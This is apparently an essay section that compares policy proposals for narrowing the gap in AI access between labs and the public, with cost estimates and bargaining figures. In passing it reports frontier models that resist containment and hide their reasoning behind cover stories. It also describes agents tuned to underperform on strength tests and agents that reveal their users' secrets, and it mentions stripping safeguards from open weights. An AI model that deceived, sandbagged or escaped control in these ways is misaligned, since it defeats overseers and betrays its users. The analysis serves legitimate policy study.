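People are less accurate than the best models at many kinds of checking, but they tend to make different mistakes, so even a poor human checker can be useful. As an invented example, suppose a strong model accepts 5% of false claims. If its user adds a second model that also accepts 5%, and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, both models will accept 2.6% of false claims. If she instead asks a friend who accepts 30% of false claims, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the model's, the model and the friend will both accept 2.5%. The friend would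 probably also object to more true claims, which would take time to sort out.

The friend's check easily becomes less independent. If he reads the model's verdict before forming his own, the correlation might rise to 0.3, and the two together would then accept 4.5% of false claims, hardly better than the 5% for the model alone. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who consulted a chatbot usually accepted its wrong answers, which suggests that this danger is real. The friend should therefore write down his own view before he looks at the model's.

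People also share mistakes that have nothing to do with AI. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, voting did not correct the error when most members of a group began with the same mistaken belief. Site owners who repeated the wrong PHP setting had copied it from one another, whatever tools they used. A varied group is more useful than a uniform one only if its members check for themselves.

First-hand knowledge provides stronger independence because it adds evidence that no model has processed. Security companies could not tell from studying PHP's code whether anyone had broken into a real server. Greig reports that two companies announced successful attacks and then retracted the claims. Perplexity's decoy servers provided better evidence because they recorded an attack as it happened.

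A person with less access to AI often has first-hand evidence that a frontier model lacks. A patient knows that she has already taken today's dose, and a shopkeeper knows that he never ordered the goods on an invoice. A thousand copies of a frontier model that read only a house seller's brochure will all miss the damp in the cellar if the brochure doesn't mention it. The last tenant knows about the damp without using any AI, but that helps the buyer only if she can reach him.

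## Proposals for narrowing the gap

People can have sufficient access to AI models without having equal access. Access is sufficient when it lets people check what they are exposed to. For example, a house buyer whose model is worse than the seller's can still learn about damp if she can reach the last tenant. Equal access would give everyone the same models in similar amounts, but it would not always be sufficient. Two users with identical models for checking an AI system would both detect very little if that system were far more capable than their models.

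### Public release before internal reuse

The most ambitious proposal would give the public access to the laboratories' best models. It began as an amendment to a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a US law meant partly to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. One provision would require a company that had trained a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

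Amodei's rule would slow the companies down, but they could keep the new model to themselves during the delay. Two days later, Patel proposed that the public should have access to the model during that time. Under this proposal, a company could not use a model to help build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days.

This would give a company racing its competitors a reason to release its models promptly. The 90 days start only at release, so each week it holds back a model would also delay that model's successor by a week.

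However, the rule covers only building successors, so a company could keep a model private and use it for anything else, such as mathematics or trading. The rule would also do little to change how much AI people can run. Parekh (2026) estimates in *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* that a $200-a-month subscription yields at most about 60 million tokens of output a month from the best public models. A single research run at Anthropic used 31 million in about 36 hours. AdamYedidia (2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked investment letter in *Dwarkesh on public model release*. According to the letter, Anthropic itself accounts for roughly a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year.

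The main objection comes from Anthropic and OpenAI employees who think the strongest internal models are unsafe to release. Mills reports that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or give a cover story. Some people she spoke to would keep such models inside the companies and offer outsiders only selected products, such as ones for science or business.

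Patel replies that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use for building its successor. If a company's monitors can't catch a user making a bioweapon, the company can't rely on them to stop a swarm of agents from corrupting the next model's training data. Anthropic's spokesperson partly agreed, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

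This reply is convincing when the danger lies in the model's own behaviour, but weaker when the danger is misuse. A company knows its staff, and few of them are trying to trick the model into helping with a weapon, but among a billion users somebody will keep trying. Patel partly allows for this by accepting that companies could take the time to build filters, and that the public version could even refuse to do advanced AI research. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos to develop new models as long as the public had Fable. The public version would then lack the most dangerous abilities, but a tenant could still use it to check a lease.

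AdamYedidia found most of the argument persuasive but doubted that a period of public release without reported problems would show that a model was safe for self-improvement. The doubt is reasonable because users report only what they notice, and nobody noticed the Philadelphia tip for more than two months.

Patel's rule is still only a proposal, but Anthropic has begun a small trial of Amodei's. The company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at improving future models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Even if there are good reasons for that pause, it widens the gap in access between the company and the public.

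A 14-day wait is too new to have results, so the best available evidence is a forecast. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by about two months. Both estimates are very uncertain. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one, and would prefer to pause AI research altogether while seeking an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

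Others object to who is proposing the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, Karpf (2026) asked whether the AI industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Scientific American had described similar suspicions that the company's warnings were a business strategy. This objection counts more against a voluntary wait, which Anthropic can end at any time, than against a law that binds every company.

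### Access for selected checkers

A company can give a model to people who do checks on the public's behalf, instead of releasing it to everyone. This narrows the gap between the company and the people doing the checks, but others benefit only if the results reach them, as the PHP repair did.

Access to the inside of a company may matter more to auditors than access to a strong model. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. They would judge whether the company's safety practices are adequate and work as it describes. In September, Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators, and it has begun working with them. Amodei would also require testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and let the government block a model's release or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to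 the public.

Lifland supports all of this but expects disputes about which models to block, because risk assessment isn't yet advanced enough to resolve them. Evaluators may also be unable to publish their evidence, as METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic showed. A law on embedded evaluators would therefore help outsiders more if it also specified what the evaluators may publish and who decides.

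A small group of checkers has other weaknesses. If they all use the same company's model, they are likely to miss some of the same things. Trusted groups also leak information, as the early publication of the PHP attack and repair showed.

The known results come from software defenders and safety evaluators. The case for wider access for journalists and consumer agencies still rests on argument, and their needs are different. A reporter who suspects that a lender's chatbot steers poor customers towards expensive loans needs to run thousands of test conversations with it. She doesn't need a model that can break into computers, but she does need money and either the lender's permission or a law that makes permission unnecessary.

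### Open-weight models

Open-weight models narrow the quality gap to some months, and nobody can withdraw them.

Large companies already benefit from Chinese AI models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, and one version summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and neither company has paid the developers.

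These figures come from an investigation by the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, who regard the trend as a threat. Their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), makes several objections.

One risk is that attackers who have a model's weights can strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. In September, an American AI developer reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had five months earlier considered too dangerous for general release. The chairmen also cite public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks used a tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

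Another objection is that users may not know which model they are running. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how it behaves. If someone uses such a model to check other AI systems, a hidden bias would be worse than limited ability, because the user would have no reason to correct for it.

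The chairmen also fear dependence on Chinese models, warning that removing them later could take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, which is a serious burden but considerably smaller than the one the chairmen predict for the country.

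The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes an investigation into, among other things, whether Americans have to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The chairmen want a national effort to develop American models that companies can download, and the report does not oppose open weights as such. According to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), a bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote such American models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Some already exist, such as Amazon's Ergo, which Lambert discusses in *Podcast #21* (2026).

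Open-weight American models would address the worries about origin and dependence on China, but not the worry about attackers, who can strip the safeguards from an American model just as easily. The developer also could not recall a model after releasing it, so both tenants and fraudsters could keep using it.

### Arming attackers or relying on a few

Widening access to AI models gives them to attackers as well as to the people who check them. Restricting access leaves the checking to a few organisations that have limited time and their own interests.

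The case for restricting access is strongest in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders can use the same ability to find security flaws, and a head start lets defenders find them first. Judging by Zhipu's model, the restriction on Mythos Preview gave defenders about five months. That is longer than the 71 days between the first report of a full attack on PHP and the fix, but a head start doesn't help website owners who never install fixes.

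The case for wider access is strongest for private dealings. Specialists can inspect PHP's code for everyone, but they can't inspect every lease, invoice and sales conversation. Usually only the person affected sees these, so she has to check them or have them checked.

Checking an invoice and designing a pathogen mostly require different abilities. A person checking an invoice needs a model that reads carefully, does arithmetic and knows some law. Wider access to dangerous biological abilities would add attackers but hardly any checkers, since almost nobody needs to design a pathogen to check something that affects them. Releasing a strong model with filters and reserving its dangerous abilities for vetted defenders would therefore give most people what they need. This is roughly how Anthropic divided Fable from Mythos.

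Filtering doesn't remove the conflict. Filters sometimes refuse legitimate requests, such as the shop owner's attempt to test her own login page, and determined users sometimes get past them. Harmful persuasion is also hard to separate from legitimate uses, because a model that can explain a contract clearly can also write a convincing fraudulent email. But withholding strong models from the public would do little to stop such fraud, since retraining can make even a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as a much larger one.

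### A baseline agent for everyone

If checking an invoice doesn't require the best model, a government could guarantee everyone a model that is good enough. Sharp and colleagues discuss this idea under the name "universal basic agency". Access to an AI agent would count as what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever their aims in life. Everyone would be entitled to a useful agent, even if some people had stronger agents or more of them. The government could supply these agents or subsidise private ones.

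The running costs of a protective assistant, or warden, look manageable. Suppose a warden monitors 50 conversations a year for each person, writes 20 notes of 100 tokens in each conversation, and rereads an average of 5,000 tokens before each note. At July prices, GPT-5.6 Luna would cost about $1.12 per person a year, or $67 million for a country of 60 million people. Sol, the strongest version, would cost $28 per person, or about $1.7 billion. These usage figures are invented, and the totals leave out staff, user support and any lengthy reasoning by the model. Luna might be enough, since weak wardens did nearly as well as strong ones in simulations, but nobody has confirmed this with people.

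Sharp and colleagues list several objections. A single provider could lock everybody into its product and weaken competition, and governments have a mixed record with digital services. Some people, such as those disputing a tax bill, would also have reason to distrust a government's agent. Subsidies would let them choose another provider, but the money might then go to companies that want to sell them something.

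A free AI agent is of little use if websites block it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how American law gives online platforms wide freedom to block agents, even when a user has authorised them. For example, the standard emerging in a lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity requires an agent to have permission from both the user and the platform. A shop could therefore block an agent that would have warned its customers.

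Pattison and colleagues want a strong presumption that people may send an authenticated agent wherever they may go themselves. Platforms could still restrict agents to prevent a concrete harm, but only by the least restrictive means. Platforms have real grievances, including heavy automated traffic, the copying of their content and criminals who impersonate users. In a 2000 case, one company's software accounted for about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic before a court stopped it. Limiting how often each agent may visit would deal with heavy traffic without shutting out all agents.

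Whoever supplies a baseline agent should also test whether it represents its users faithfully. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for their users, shows that reaching an agreement doesn't prove that an agent did so. A government that chose agents by how many deals they closed could choose one that reveals its users' secrets.

A fixed baseline can't be sufficient for long in bargaining, because the price a bike fetches depends partly on how the two agents compare, as in Project Deal. As other people's agents improve, the baseline would have to rise with them, whereas a calculator will always be good enough to multiply two primes. Universal basic agency is still a proposal for research and has no results yet.

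### Matching agents by strength

Another way to deal with unequal bargaining is to keep unequal agents apart, as boxing does with weight classes. Each agent would carry an independent tester's rating of its strength, and users could tell their agents to deal only with equally strong ones. This would reduce the effects of the gap without closing it.

Developers have built some of the tools needed to vet AI agents. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes signed credentials that tie each of an agent's skills and tools to its identity, so that another agent can verify them before the two work together. These credentials show an agent's skills and permissions, but not how well it negotiates. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) notes that one widely used standard already guards against impersonation with signed "agent cards", but its authors knew of no existing work that checks the quality of the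 negotiation.

Liang and Xu's simulations suggest what a user might gain. A seller represented by GPT-5-mini kept 58.1% of the profit against a buyer with the same model and 47.7% against one with the stronger GPT-5.2. If half the buyers have each model, a seller who deals with everybody keeps 52.9% on average. Refusing the stronger half raises her share to 58.1%, but this pays only if it lowers her chance of a sale by less than about 9%:

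1 − 52.9/58.1 ≈ 0.09.

Turning away half of all buyers might be harmless if she were selling a popular phone, but with an unusual used bike it would probably cost her more than it gained.

Testing an agent's strength would also be difficult. Its strength depends on its opponent, as the uneven results for Qwen3-Max show, so a single grade could mislead. A company could also instruct a strong agent to bargain badly during the test, then use its full ability on customers who trusted the grade. Strength credentials are still only a proposal, and one of the weaker ones.

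Some protections don't require measuring strength. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that a user approve any large or irreversible commitment and that contracts include a cancellation period. An agent could also prove, for example, that an account has sufficient funds without revealing the balance. A reputation system would show others how an agent had behaved before, as long as the agent couldn't return under a new identity. A cancellation period gives the bike's owner time to look up prices before the sale becomes final. It won't help if she sees no reason to look, so the marketplace might have to show her recent prices when it asks for her approval.

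### Disclosing models and incidents

Disclosure duties narrow a gap in information but don't change the difference in strength. Pattison and colleagues propose that agents state their purpose and whom they act for, and that platforms disclose how they treat agents. Of these, disclosing an agent's purpose probably protects people most directly, since in experiments, warnings that a chatbot is meant to persuade have made people less likely to be persuaded.

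The name of the model is less useful to a person in the middle of a conversation, but it becomes important when somebody discovers a fault in that model. PHP's users could look up their version number to see whether they needed the October fix. If a company runs a renamed model, its customers can't do the same, and the company may not know where the model came from. Companies often pay nothing for open-weight models, so spending records reveal little about where those models are in use. The House chairmen's report groups some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running".

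Amodei proposes that companies publicly disclose serious incidents attributed to a new frontier model. This duty might not have covered the Philadelphia tip, because Anthropic judged its impact to be minimal. Disclosure can also be delayed because a company doesn't know about an incident. The police learned of the incident 81 days after the tip arrived, and Anthropic itself didn't know about it for the first 72. A rule that companies must inform the people affected within two days of discovering an incident would have cut the delay only to 74 days. To shorten it further, companies would have to search their records more often or give outsiders a way to ask whether a suspicious message came from their model.

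Public disclosure can help attackers if a company announces a security flaw before a repair is ready, so some reports would have to go privately to the affected people first. Companies may also search less thoroughly for flaws if everything they find exposes them to lawsuits. Amodei nevertheless wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and both consider liability insufficient without regulation. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei would also leave American states free to set stricter rules in most areas.

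Incident reports and lawsuits work best for harms that someone can identify. Sharp and colleagues observe that unequal agents can cause harm through many small disadvantages instead of one clear wrong. The owner of the $38 bike lost perhaps $27, which is too little to sue over, and no company would report the sale as an incident. To reveal losses like hers, marketplaces would have to publish the average prices each model gets for its users.
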